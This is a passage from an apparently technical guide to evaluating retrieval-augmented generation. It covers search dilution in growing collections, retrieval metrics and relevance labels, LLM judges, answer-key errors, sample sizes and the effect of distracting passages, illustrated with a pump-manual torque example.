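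LIMIT is artificial, but technical collections contain chunks like its descriptions. A parts list with forty unrelated entries has a single embedding, which represents the fact that it is a parts list fairly well but represents the individual parts badly. For a question about one of those parts, lexical retrieval is the better first choice. If the question may also be worded differently from the chunk, a reranker can help, provided the list of candidates is long enough to include the right chunk. Weller and colleagues gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro all 46 descriptions and all 1,000 questions at once, and it answered every question correctly.

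### What happens as a collection grows

Subedi and colleagues, at the University of Wyoming, studied what happens when the collection grows. They had noticed a problem in a chatbot for the Wyoming Department of Transportation, which searches 1,128 documents, including construction specifications, design manuals, crash reports and annual reports. One question was about safety considerations for inspecting a crusher site, where machines break rock into gravel. The answer is in the construction manual, which has about 6,600 chunks. But the word "safety" drew the search towards the crash reports, which have about 30,900, and the chatbot answered about highway safety plans instead.

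To isolate the effect of collection size, Subedi and colleagues took 32 questions for which people had identified the source documents, 16 in total. They began with an index of those 16 documents and added others at random, with five different draws at each intermediate size. The questions, the embedding model and the number of retrieved chunks (ten) stayed the same. The search was exact, so no chunks were missed through approximate indexing. A chunk counted as relevant only if it came from the question's own source document.

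| Documents in the index | Precision at 10 | Recall at 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | .831 | 1.000 |
| 54 | .759 | .975 |
| 100 | .672 | .938 |
| 200 | .559 | .931 |
| 400 | .472 | .906 |
| 700 | .358 | .838 |
| 1,128 | .281 | .750 |

As the collection grew from 54 to 1,128 documents, precision fell by 63 percent and recall by 23 percent, although every source document was in the index throughout. The fall in recall is more serious because a model can answer from one good chunk among ten, but at full size the search missed about a quarter of the source documents.

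The precision figures probably understate how well the search worked, because a chunk from another document counted as wrong even if it contained the answer. The size of the fall is uncertain with only 32 questions. On a different index of the same documents, full-collection recall for these questions was only .188. The direction of the change is much clearer, since both measures fell at every step.

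### Measuring dilution

Subedi and colleagues call this effect vector search dilution. To measure it, they assign each question to a category, such as design manuals. Let $A$ be the proportion of results that come from this category when the program searches the whole collection, and $B$ the proportion when it searches the category alone. The dilution is then

$$\delta=1-\frac{A}{B}$$

$B$ is close to 1 by design, so $\delta$ is roughly the share of places taken by other categories. $\delta$ was .53 for the design manuals, with 1,405 chunks, and .10 for the construction manuals, with 6,641. Size wasn't the only factor, because the annual reports were also a small category but had a $\delta$ of just .12.

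This calculation needs questions with known categories. For a wider check, the researchers used every chunk as a question and counted how many of its ten nearest neighbours came from other categories. They did this with documents from the state transport agencies of Wyoming, California, Colorado, Minnesota, Oregon, Texas and Florida. Across 65 categories, smaller ones tended to have more dilution, with a rank correlation of −.62 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relation).

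Some of that correlation arises because a small category has fewer chunks that could be neighbours. California showed almost no correlation at first (−.10) because it publishes its standard specifications as huge single files. When the researchers used the sections inside those files as categories, the correlation was −.85. A developer can run this check before writing any test questions, but has to choose categories that fit how the organisation packages its documents.

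### Restricting the search to one category

If other categories crowd out the right one, the system can search only that category, provided it can tell which one the question belongs to. Subedi and colleagues compared a hard restriction, which assigns each question to a single category, with a soft one. The soft version searches the few categories whose average embeddings are closest to the question's embedding. It also searches the whole collection and merges the results by reciprocal rank fusion, so the results of the full search are still included if it picks the wrong categories.

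The difference was largest on a test collection made from nine public sources, such as emails, company filings and software help pages. The questions didn't name their source, and the language model that chose the category was right only 33 percent of the time. Hard restriction cut correct answers from 78.2 to 56.4 percent. Soft restriction raised them to 82.7 percent. Soft restriction didn't significantly reduce correctness on any of the four collections in the main comparison, but it reduced faithfulness on two.

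An organisation doesn't need to sort its documents into categories first. When a program grouped the Wyoming documents by their embeddings, a trained classifier assigned questions to the right group 74.8 percent of the time, compared with 78.7 percent for categories made by people.

On the Wyoming chatbot itself, restricting the search improved retrieval but did not clearly improve the answers. The next table covers 200 questions answered by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Precision is defined more loosely here than in the growth experiment, because any chunk from the right category counts, even if it doesn't come from the source document.

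| Search method | Precision at 10 | Correct answers | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole collection | .77 | 25.5% | .61 |
| Whole collection, dense and lexical merged | .75 | 27.0% | .58 |
| One category, chosen by a language model | .85 | 24.1% | .62 |
| Several steps, with a search tool for each category | .86 | 33.5% | .35 |

Merging dense and lexical rankings didn't reduce the crowding. Restricting the search did, but none of the differences in correctness was statistically significant. One likely reason is that a chunk from the right manual can still come from the wrong page or the wrong edition.

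The last row is a form of agentic retrieval, in which the model could search up to five times before answering. It had the highest precision but by far the lowest faithfulness. Subedi and colleagues tested several possible causes, including poor choice of category, the format of the answers and repeated evidence, and none explained the drop. Giving the model all its evidence in a single step didn't restore faithfulness either. They conclude that the model probably goes wrong when it combines statements from several sources, but they reached this conclusion by elimination and didn't test it directly.

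An LLM judge produced the faithfulness scores, so a person also rated 78 answers without knowing which system had written them. This rater also scored the multi-step answers as less faithful, but the gap was .17, compared with .56 in the LLM's scores for the same answers. The two sets of scores correlated at only .13 across individual answers. There was only one rater, so the direction of the effect is better supported than its size.

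Most of the controlled comparisons also used small open language models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and one of these models both wrote and judged most of the answers. In an earlier set-up, with a different prompt and index, the multi-step system was slightly more faithful than the plain one (.39 against .35). A current frontier model may not lose faithfulness in the same way. The growth experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it measured the search before any language model wrote an answer.

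### When a larger collection helps

More documents can make a system better at answering general-knowledge questions. Ning, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Less LLM, More Documents*, divided 264 million web pages into 12 equal parts and added them to the searchable collection one at a time. They used three sets of everyday questions and always gave the language model eight chunks. As the collection grew, those chunks became more likely to contain the answer, but the improvement levelled off after about six parts.

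The answers also improved. On real questions typed into Google, a model with 4 billion parameters scored 40.3 for word overlap with the reference answer when it could search one part, 44.2 with two and 47.9 with all twelve. With two parts, it beat a model twice its size that searched only one.

The two findings are compatible because an added document may supply an answer, whether new to the collection or a copy of one already there, but it also takes up some of the limited space in the context. The first effect is strong on the web. For example, one of Ning and colleagues' questions is which soft drink used the slogan "Obey your thirst", and any page about Sprite's advertising would answer it. The first effect was almost absent in the Wyoming experiment because the answers were in the index from the start and the scoring gave no credit for copies elsewhere, so new documents could do little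 except crowd out the passages that counted.

The measures differ too. Ning and colleagues counted a search as a success if the answer's text appeared anywhere in the eight chunks, even if the other seven were useless. By that standard, a chunk about a different pump containing "60" would count as a success for the torque question. Ning and colleagues also warn against applying their results to company collections, whose contents language models have mostly not seen in training.

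For the pump maker, adding the 2024 manual to an index that holds only the 2019 one is clearly worthwhile, because no other document contains the new torque. Adding the manuals for forty similar pumps lets the system answer questions about those pumps, but makes this pump's torque chunk harder to find. If technicians need all the manuals, filtering by pump model and edition is safer than using a larger k, as long as the question or the technician's job sheet identifies the pump. If neither does, a soft restriction keeps the full search as a fallback.

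## Measuring retrieval: precision, recall and the labels behind them

A developer can test whether a filter, a reranker or a larger k helps by running the same questions through the search with and without the change and comparing the scores. Each score is calculated from the ranking and a set of labels that mark the relevant chunks. The calculation is simple, but the labels are harder to get right because they depend on who made them, what rule they followed and which chunks they labelled.

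### Five scores for one ranking

Suppose three chunks in a collection are relevant to a question. The search returns five chunks, of which those at ranks 1 and 3 are relevant, and misses the remaining relevant chunk. Let $r_i$ be 1 if the chunk at rank $i$ is relevant and 0 if not, and let $R$ be the number of relevant chunks in the whole collection. Then

$$P@k=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}r_i\qquad\text{and}\qquad \mathrm{Recall}@k=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{k}r_i$$

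Precision at 5 is 2/5, or 0.40, and recall at 5 is 2/3, or 0.67. Neither changes if the retriever returns the same five chunks in a different order.

Other scores reward a search for putting relevant chunks near the top. Reciprocal rank (1 divided by the rank of the first relevant chunk) is 1.00 in this example. Average precision takes the precision at each rank that holds a relevant chunk, adds these values and divides by $R$:

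$$AP@k=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{k}r_i\,P@i=\frac{1}{3}\left(\frac{1}{1}+\frac{2}{3}\right)=0.56$$

The missing chunk adds nothing to the sum but still counts in $R$.

Normalised discounted cumulative gain (nDCG) also works with graded labels, such as 2 for a full answer and 1 for a partial one. It divides each chunk's grade $g_i$ by a number that grows with the rank, adds up the results, and compares the total with that of the best possible ranking:

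$$\mathrm{nDCG}@k=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{k} g^{*}_i/\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $g^{*}_i$ is the grade at rank $i$ when the chunks with the highest grades come first. With yes-or-no labels, a relevant chunk earns 1 at rank 1, 0.63 at rank 2 and 0.50 at rank 3. The example earns 1.50 out of a possible 2.13, so its nDCG is 0.70.

The next table compares this ranking with a worse one, in which the same two relevant chunks come last.

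| Score | Relevant chunks at ranks 1 and 3 | Relevant chunks at ranks 4 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision at 5 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Recall at 5 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Reciprocal rank | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Average precision | 0.56 | 0.22 |
| nDCG at 5 | 0.70 | 0.38 |

If all five chunks go to the language model, it receives the same text in both cases. As *Beyond Relevance* (Samuel, Yates and colleagues, 2026) points out, each score that depends on order assumes a way that a person browses a list of results, and researchers have since proposed scores for results that a language model will read. The order still matters if the developer later cuts k from five to three to save money, because the better ranking would keep both relevant chunks and the worse one would lose both.

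### Scores from different collections are not comparable

When only one chunk in the collection is relevant, precision at 10 cannot exceed 0.1, even if the search finds that chunk every time. A search that finds only five of fifty relevant chunks scores 0.5. A score of 0.1 can therefore be the best possible result for a parts manual, where one table row answers the question, but a poor result for a collection of news articles.

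Recall has the opposite limit, because ten results can't contain fifty relevant chunks. *Practical RAG Evaluation* (Dallaire, 2025) corrects for this by dividing the number of relevant chunks found by $\min(k,R)$, the most that k results could contain. Finding five of fifty relevant chunks in the first ten results then scores 0.5 instead of 0.1.

A recent evaluation shows how far this limit can lower recall. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a yearly evaluation run by NIST, the US standards institute, in which research teams search the same documents for the same questions. For its 2026 task on retrieval-augmented generation, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026), in *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, searched about 553 million web documents and submitted an average of 57.5 per question. Their precision was 0.455 and their recall was 0.118. These figures imply roughly 220 relevant documents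 per question, so recall would have been only about 0.26 even if every submitted document had been relevant. On the 25 questions that people checked fact by fact, the submitted documents still scored 0.910 for coverage of the needed facts, because many of the relevant documents repeat one another.

### Pooling and missing labels

The researchers at Cranfield in England who set the pattern for retrieval tests in the 1960s labelled every document for every question. That is no longer possible at the scale of the 2024 TREC task, which had 113.5 million passages and 301 questions, or about 34 billion pairs. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) explains that TREC instead uses pooling. Several systems run the same question, the organisers combine their top results into a pool, and people label only the passages in it. Even this usually takes about six trained contractors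 two to four weeks.

For each question in the 2024 task, the organisers pooled the first 20 passages from each of 77 rankings (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024, *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*). The systems found many of the same passages, so the 1,540 results per question reduced to an average pool of 332 distinct passages. NIST's assessors labelled the full pools for 27 questions.

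Every passage outside the pool counts as not relevant, which can distort scores in either direction. Suppose the example collection contains a fourth relevant chunk that nobody labelled. If the search returned it at rank 2, true precision is 0.60 and true recall 0.75, but the measured values are still 0.40 and 0.67. If the search missed it, measured precision is correct, but measured recall is 0.67 when true recall is 0.50. Recall is harder to trust than precision because checking it requires knowing about relevant chunks that no system returned, whereas someone can check precision by reading the k results.

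Missing labels do the most harm to good new systems, because these find relevant passages that the older, pooled systems missed. Kochergin and Konovalov (2026), in *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels*, measured this with 858 questions from conversations on 11 subjects, including law, medicine and hardware. They ran four searches of increasing quality, kept the top five documents from each, and picked out the cases where none of the five was labelled relevant. An LLM judge found that those documents contained the answer anyway in 28 percent of such cases with the weakest search and 72 percent with the strongest.

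An LLM judge might mark too many documents as relevant, so Kochergin and Konovalov checked the result in other ways. A second AI model, which wasn't told which search had produced the documents, found the same trend. Some of the documents were near-copies of a labelled one, so they were relevant by the test's own standard. A small language model also answered 62 to 67 percent of the questions correctly from documents the test counted as irrelevant, compared with 1 percent when it had no documents. The answer was usually close to the labelled passage, for example in the next chunk of the same page, or in a document that the test's builders had deliberately included as a near miss.

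In collections that repeat many facts, such as company filings, a test that accepts only one passage per fact will mark many good results as failures. A company can build its own small pool of chunks to label by combining the top results of lexical, dense and reranked search. It then has to label any new chunks that later versions of the search retrieve, or an improved version may appear worse.

### The rule for relevance

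The pump manuals show how much a score can depend on the rule that the labels follow. A technician asks for the casing-bolt torque, and the search returns five chunks:

1. the torque table from the 2019 manual (45 N·m)
2. instructions from the 2024 manual for inspecting the casing bolts
3. the torque table from the 2024 manual (60 N·m)
4. the order in which to tighten the bolts, from the same section of the 2024 manual
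5. the torque table for a different pump

| A chunk is relevant if it | Relevant ranks | Precision at 5 | Reciprocal rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| comes from the 2024 manual | 2, 3, 4 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| comes from that manual's torque section | 3, 4 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| gives a torque for casing bolts | 1, 3, 5 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| gives the current torque for this pump | 3 | 0.20 | 0.33 |

Two of the rules give the same precision, but they count almost entirely different chunks as relevant. Under the rule that accepts any casing-bolt torque, a search that ranks the superseded figure first gets a perfect reciprocal rank. The two rules that require only the right manual or section exclude both torque tables from the wrong source, but they accept chunks that don't give the torque. Recall varies even more between rules. It is 1.00 under the strictest rule, because the only relevant chunk is among the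 five retrieved, and 0.01 under the loosest rule if the 2024 manual has 300 chunks.

The same thing happens in published results. The Wyoming study's two figures for precision at 10 on the full collection were .281 and .77. They differ partly because the second used a looser rule, though the questions also differed. TREC's grades also leave open which passages to count as relevant. In 2024, a grade of 1 meant that a passage was on topic but contained no part of an answer, and a grade of 2 or 3 meant that it contained at least part of one. On average, assessors gave 157 passages per question a grade of 1 or higher and 84 a grade of 2 or higher.

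The meaning of the grades also changed from one year to the next. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) describes a task in which the questions were several sentences long and the grade depended on how many parts of the question a passage covered. A passage that fully answered one part got a 2, and only a passage that covered four or more got a 4. A torque table that answered only one part would therefore never earn the top grade, even if it was the one chunk essential to the technician.

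Even with one written rule, people disagree. Researchers usually measure this with Cohen's kappa,

$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is how often two judges agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. Identical labels give 1 and chance agreement gives 0. For graded labels, a weighted version penalises large disagreements more than small ones. *NormasTCU* (2026) reports 3,048 human judgments on a specialist collection, the regulations of Brazil's federal audit court. The two judges who agreed best among the four reached a weighted kappa of 0.73.

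### Language models as judges of relevance

An LLM judge is far cheaper than a team of assessors. In 2024 it labelled pools for all 301 questions, while people managed 27. Upadhyay and colleagues used a program called UMBRELA, which gave GPT-4o a question and a passage and asked for a grade from 0 to 3. They then ranked the 77 systems twice, once by the human labels and once by the model's, and compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau:

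$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{C+D}$$

$C$ is the number of pairs of systems that both rankings put in the same order, and $D$ is the number they put in opposite orders. For nDCG at 20, tau was 0.89, so the two sets of labels gave opposite orders for roughly one pair in 18. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that the model's labels could replace human ones for ranking systems in evaluations of this kind. Agreement on single questions was much weaker, with an average tau of 0.55.

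Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, objected that easy comparisons between very good and very bad systems account for much of the overall figure. Among the 20 best systems, tau fell to 0.51, which means that LLM and human labels ranked about a quarter of the pairs in opposite order. Chance may explain some of this, since only 27 questions had human labels. But a developer choosing between two decent configurations has to make the same kind of close comparison.

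A deeper objection to using a model to write the labels is that judging relevance and retrieving relevant passages are the same task. Soboroff argues that the labels limit the performance a test can measure. A search program that is better than the model loses points wherever it is right and the model is wrong. If the model is the better judge, the developer could use it as the search program, but would then have nothing independent to measure it with.

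Clarke and Dietz demonstrated the problem with a ranking that a University of Waterloo team had designed to exploit the automatic labels. The team used a language model to make the final ordering, and came fifth by UMBRELA's labels but 28th by human labels. Clarke and Dietz also simulated every team using UMBRELA as its last reranker. Twelve systems then scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels, but between 0.68 and 0.72 by human labels. The reranking also improved results by the human labels, so the model was useful within the search, but its own labels could not measure how useful it was.

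This can also happen by accident, in a milder form. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, trained an embedding model on passages that an AI agent kept during its research. When they scored the model against the agent's choices on other questions, nDCG at 10 rose from 0.751 to 0.793. On 22 questions with labels from other sources, it rose from 0.713 to 0.720. The two sets of questions differed, but much of the larger gain may reflect only a closer match to how the agent selects passages.

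For a company with a single system, the level of a score often matters more than its place in a ranking, and LLM labels are weaker for measuring levels than for ranking systems. On the 27 questions that people also labelled in 2024, UMBRELA marked an average of 110 passages as relevant (a grade of 2 or more), 31 percent more than the 84 that human assessors marked in the same pools. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises earlier work on Brazilian Portuguese collections, in which LLM labels reproduced the human ranking of systems for nDCG and reciprocal rank, but not for precision at 10 or recall at 10.

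More recent results also show automatic judges agreeing with humans more closely on system rankings than on single labels. At TREC 2025, the best automatic judges matched the human grades only 30 to 34 percent of the time, on a five-grade scale. Yet the same two systems came first and second under both sets of labels, and the best system's nDCG at 30 was 0.693 with human labels and 0.676 with automatic ones. Errors on single passages can largely cancel out over thousands of labels if they don't favour any one system.

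By 2026, TREC's official retrieval scores counted a document as relevant if UMBRELA gave it a grade of 2 or more, so the choice of model affected which documents counted. Irankhah and colleagues compared three LLM judges on 22 earlier questions. Pairs of judges gave the same grade in 38 to 57 percent of cases. Ministral-3-14B labelled the most documents relevant, at 76 percent of the pool, compared with 49 percent for GPT-5.5. Judges of whole answers also vary. When Zendel and colleagues changed only the judge, their system's win rate against a baseline moved from 17.5 to 45 percent. *TREC Auto Judge*, a project that compares such judges across several TREC tasks, began because there was little evidence that each task had picked the best one.

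Human labels aren't a perfect standard either. The 2024 study by Upadhyay and colleagues had no second set of human labels, so it can't separate the model's errors from ordinary disagreement between people. Soboroff, though he opposes LLM labels, cites Ellen Voorhees's 1998 finding that replacing one human judge with another changes many labels but hardly affects the ranking of systems.

LLM judges' errors are a particular concern for technical text. Soboroff also cites a study by Alaofi and colleagues, which found that passages wrongly labelled relevant often contained words from the question. The 2019 torque table contains all the words in the technician's question. A judge given only the question and the passage can't detect that a newer edition exists, so the developer has to specify the required pump and edition in the judge's instructions.

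LLM labels seem good enough to tell clearly different configurations apart, provided the judge isn't also the reranker. Before anyone quotes a precision figure as a fact about the system, specialists should label a random sample of the same chunks to estimate the judge's error rate.

### Mistakes in the answer key

Reference answers written by people also contain errors. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (Spörer, 2026) describes a test with 2,967 hand-made reference answers about 495 annual reports. Before the main experiment, Spörer ran some of the language models on all the questions and reread the report whenever an LLM judge marked a model's answer wrong. This check found 67 reference answers that were incomplete and 15 that contained a claim the report didn't support, together 2.8 percent of the total.

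The true error rate was probably higher, because this check finds a mistake only when a model disagrees with the key. If the annotator and the models all misread a table in the same way, the error stays in the key. Checking only the models' failures also tends to inflate their scores, since answers wrongly marked correct are not rechecked.

The annotators worked full-time for several weeks with no deadlines and were told to check every answer twice, yet Spörer's human baseline is 82.8 percent accuracy. People confused figures for one division with figures for the whole company, or found only half of a table that continued on another page. If 3 percent of an answer key is wrong, a perfect system would score about 97 percent, so the difference between scores of 96 and 98 percent is little reason to prefer one system over another.

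### Questions written from the chunks

Writing test questions by hand is slow, so many developers have a language model do it. A program picks a chunk, the model writes a question that the chunk answers, and the program labels that chunk as the only correct result. This takes little effort and needs no pooling, but the test differs from real use in several ways.

The model's questions make the search look better than it is, for two reasons. First, they tend to reuse the chunk's wording. From the 2024 manual the model would write "What is the torque for the housing screws?", and lexical retrieval would easily find the chunk. It would be less likely to find it for a technician who asks about "casing bolts". Second, the model writes each question from a single chunk that contains the answer, so the test has no questions that need three sections of the manual and none that the collection can't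 answer.

The test is even worse at detecting damaged documents. If the OCR program failed to read the 2024 torque table, no chunk contains it, so the model never writes a question about it. The test could then show perfect recall even if that table was the most important page in the collection.

Other effects lower the score. If a second chunk gives the same answer, finding it doesn't count as a success. A question such as "What is the maximum torque?" is clear when read beside its chunk, but on its own it could refer to any of forty pumps. Because errors can raise or lower the score, a developer can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount.

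A retriever used to build a test can have an advantage in it. If annotators read only the passages that one retriever finds, they never see what it misses. Kochergin and Konovalov report that MTRAG's organisers acknowledge a likely bias towards the retriever they used to build the test, which is based on conversations.

Real questions avoid most of these faults. The questions in the 2024 TREC task came from Bing's search logs, with the spelling mistakes left in. A pump maker could use support emails or technicians' past searches, and ask a specialist to find the answers in the printed manual rather than the index. If there are too few real questions, someone who hasn't seen the chunk can reword the generated ones, and a specialist can discard those that don't identify the pump.

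### How many questions are enough

A test set is a sample of the questions that users might ask, so its score carries sampling error. Suppose the search finds the right chunk for 90 of 100 questions. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, gives the range of true success rates that fit this result:

$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}$$

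Here $\hat p$ is the observed rate, $n$ the number of questions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. With $\hat p=0.9$ and $n=100$, the interval runs from about 83 to 94 percent. Halving its width takes about four times as many questions. With the same $\hat p$ and $n=400$, the interval runs from 87 to 93 percent.

Measuring rare failures also requires a large test. If the search never returned a superseded edition in 100 questions, the true rate could still be as high as 3.7 percent by the same formula, which could be too high for questions about torque values.

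Scores such as nDCG aren't simple counts of successes, so researchers usually estimate the error in these scores by bootstrapping. A program draws a set of questions at random from the original ones, allowing repeats, and computes the average score. It does this thousands of times and reports the range that contains the middle 95 percent of the averages. Irankhah and colleagues measured an average nDCG at 30 of 0.604 on their 22 questions, with an interval from 0.539 to 0.667. Scores on single questions ranged from 0.310 to 0.857.

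When developers test two versions of a search on the same questions, they should compare the scores question by question, which removes the variation caused by some questions being harder for both versions. Even then, a small test is weak evidence that one version is better. Irankhah and colleagues found that a reranker improved results on 14 of 22 questions, but a fair coin tossed 22 times would land heads at least 14 times with a probability of about one in seven.

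These formulas assume that the questions are independent. A hundred questions about ten manuals are not independent, because one badly scanned manual can cause failures on ten of them. The developer can account for this by resampling whole manuals in the bootstrap instead of single questions. Kochergin and Konovalov similarly resampled whole conversations, and the ends of their intervals moved by at most 0.03. The effect could be larger in a technical collection where a few documents account for most of the failures.

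## What a high retrieval score does not guarantee

Good labels and a large test set make a retrieval score more trustworthy, but the score still measures only the search. The answer also depends on what information the retrieved chunks contain together and how the language model uses it.

Suppose a technician asks what torque to use for the casing bolts when the threads are oiled. The 2024 manual specifies 60 N·m, reduced by 20 percent for oiled threads, so the right answer is 48 N·m. A chunk counts as relevant if it concerns tightening or checking these bolts and comes from a current document. Each search in the table returns five chunks, two of them relevant, so precision at 5 is always 0.40.

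| Relevant chunks | Other chunks | Likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Torque table; rule on oiled threads | Three parts lists | 48 N·m |
| Torque table; service bulletin that repeats it | Three parts lists | 60 N·m |
| How to inspect the bolts; order of tightening | Three parts lists | None, or a guess |
| Torque table; rule on oiled threads | 2019 torque table; tables for two other pumps | 48 N·m, or 36 N·m from the old figure |

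Recall at 5 is also the same in every row, because each row contains the same number of relevant chunks. When the bulletin is retrieved instead of the rule on oiled threads, the answer of 60 N·m is faithful to everything the model received. *Re:CAP* (2026), which deals with company collections such as news feeds and regulatory filings, points out that common tests of faithfulness and context relevance can't detect this kind of omission.

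The model may also receive less than the search found, because some systems trim the results to fit a length limit. Bala (2026), in *Recall Is Not Enough*, tested an extreme limit of 160 tokens on questions that need facts from several Wikipedia articles. Even when the first five results included every needed paragraph, trimming removed the answer in 27 percent of cases. A small language model then matched the reference answer exactly 11 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent when the answer remained. The 27 percent includes some cases where the answer remained in different words, and most systems allow far more text. Still, developers should check that the answer is in the final prompt as well as the search results.

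### How strongly a passage distracts

Standard scores give every non-relevant chunk the same value, zero. Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, proposed a way to tell harmless ones from harmful ones. They give a language model the question $q$ and one passage $p$ that doesn't contain the answer, and instruct it to output "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. The distracting effect is the probability that the model answers anyway:

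$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p)=1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)$$

A passage scoring below 0.2 is a weak distractor, and one scoring above 0.8 is a strong distractor ("hard" in the paper). For the torque question, a parts list would probably score near 0. The 2019 torque table would probably score near 1, because it contains the kind of figure the question asks for.

Amiraz and colleagues placed one distractor beside the right passage and tested seven open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. A weak distractor lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 percentage points, and a strong one lowered it by 6 to 11. The largest model's accuracy fell from 81.1 to 75.2 percent with a strong distractor.

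Amiraz and colleagues also found that better retrieval brings in more distracting irrelevant passages. Irrelevant passages near the top of a ranking were more distracting than those further down, and a reranker raised the average distracting effect of those in the top five. They suggest that an irrelevant passage the retriever ranks highly is often one that misleads the language model too. A reranker can therefore raise precision while making the remaining irrelevant passages more harmful.

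Passages tended to rank in the same order of distracting effect across models, but the size of the effect could differ greatly. One test passage described a mistaken belief that the song "On the Road Again" first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*. Its distracting effect was 0.97 for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, 0.31 for one with 8 billion and 0.04 for one with 70 billion. A company should therefore measure the effect with the model it uses.

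In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) surrounded one relevant passage with four distractors, either all weak or all strong. Accuracy was 5 to 9 percentage points lower with the strong ones. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, it was 90.3 percent with weak distractors and 83.5 percent with strong ones. Precision, recall, reciprocal rank and nDCG are the same in both conditions.

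The harm a distractor does also depends on whether it contradicts the right passage. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 959 multiple-choice questions and looked at the ones each model could answer without context. They then added either a true passage about a different year, place or subject, or a false passage that supported the same wrong answer.

| Context | Share of questions on which the model switched to that wrong answer |
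|---|---|
| True passage about something else, alone | 29.3% |
| The same, with the right passage | 0.9% |
| False passage, alone | 75.4% |
| The same, with the right passage | 21.0% |

The true passages always stated which year, place or subject they concerned. A 2019 torque table that carries its date is similar, so it should do little harm beside the 2024 table. If the indexing program has dropped the date, the two tables seem to contradict each other, and the old one will probably affect the answer more like a false passage would.

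Most of these tests used small models and general-knowledge questions, but newer models and specialist subjects are vulnerable too. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM-4.7-Flash with outdated, irrelevant and fabricated documents mixed in. Reranking, filtering and restructuring the evidence all failed to restore the accuracy the models had with the right evidence alone. *Sieve and Sage* (2026), whose question sets include medicine and astronomy, also reports clear drops in accuracy. Both studies planted distractors deliberately, so they don't measure how often such passages turn up in practice.

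### Scores based on what the model does with a passage

Instead of asking people which passages are relevant, a developer can test which ones help the model. *Evaluating Retrieval Quality in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Salemi and Zamani, 2024) introduced a method for this called eRAG. It gives the model each retrieved document on its own, compares the resulting answer with the reference answer, and uses the result as the document's label. The developer can then calculate precision or nDCG from these labels.

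In one test in the eRAG paper, precision calculated from human labels correlated only weakly with answer quality (Kendall's tau of 0.16), compared with 0.53 for precision calculated from eRAG labels. However, the human labels applied to whole Wikipedia articles, so every passage from the right article counted as relevant. The language model was also very small by current standards, with only 60 million parameters.

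Trappolini and colleagues combined relevance and distraction in one number, the utility of a passage:

$$u(q,p)=R(q,p)\,\big(1-P(\text{NO-RESPONSE}\mid q,p)\big)$$

$R$ is 1 for a relevant passage and −1 for any other. The utility of a relevant passage is therefore the probability that the model answers from it, while the utility of a distractor is minus its distracting effect. Their score for a set of $k$ passages is called Utility and Distraction-aware Cumulative Gain (UDCG):

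$$\mathrm{UDCG}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}},\qquad x=\frac{(u_1^{+}+\gamma u_1^{-})+\dots+(u_k^{+}+\gamma u_k^{-})}{k}$$

Here $u_i^{+}$ is the utility of passage $i$ if that utility is positive and 0 otherwise, and $u_i^{-}$ is the utility if it is negative and 0 otherwise. The constant $\gamma$ sets how much distraction counts, and the paper recommends 1/3.

Suppose a context has one relevant passage with utility 0.9 and four distractors, each with a distracting effect of 0.1. The positive part is 0.9/5 = 0.18 and the negative part is −0.4/5 × 1/3 = −0.027, so the sum is 0.153 and UDCG is 0.54. If each distractor has an effect of 0.9 instead, the sum is 0.18 − 0.24 = −0.06 and UDCG is 0.49. Precision at 5 is 0.2 in both cases. The difference in UDCG looks small partly because the score can only range from 0.42 to 0.73 when $\gamma$ is 1/3. UDCG is useful for comparing contexts, but it isn't the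 probability of a correct answer.

To test UDCG, Trappolini and colleagues built ten different contexts for each question. They ranked the contexts by each retrieval score and compared that ranking with one based on the model's responses, with correct answers first, then abstentions, then wrong answers. Across the 30 combinations of model and question set, the average rank correlation was 0.64 for UDCG, 0.58 for plain precision and 0.54 for nDCG.

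The paper reports an improvement of up to 36 percent over traditional scores, but by these averages the improvement is 18 percent over nDCG and 11 percent over precision. On the biomedical set, the only specialist one, UDCG averaged 0.75 and precision 0.72. A more complicated score may therefore add little for technical collections.

eRAG averaged only 0.18 in the same test. It takes no account of distraction, and Trappolini and colleagues graded its trial answers by word overlap, which is a poor measure of correctness. A better grading method might have improved its result.

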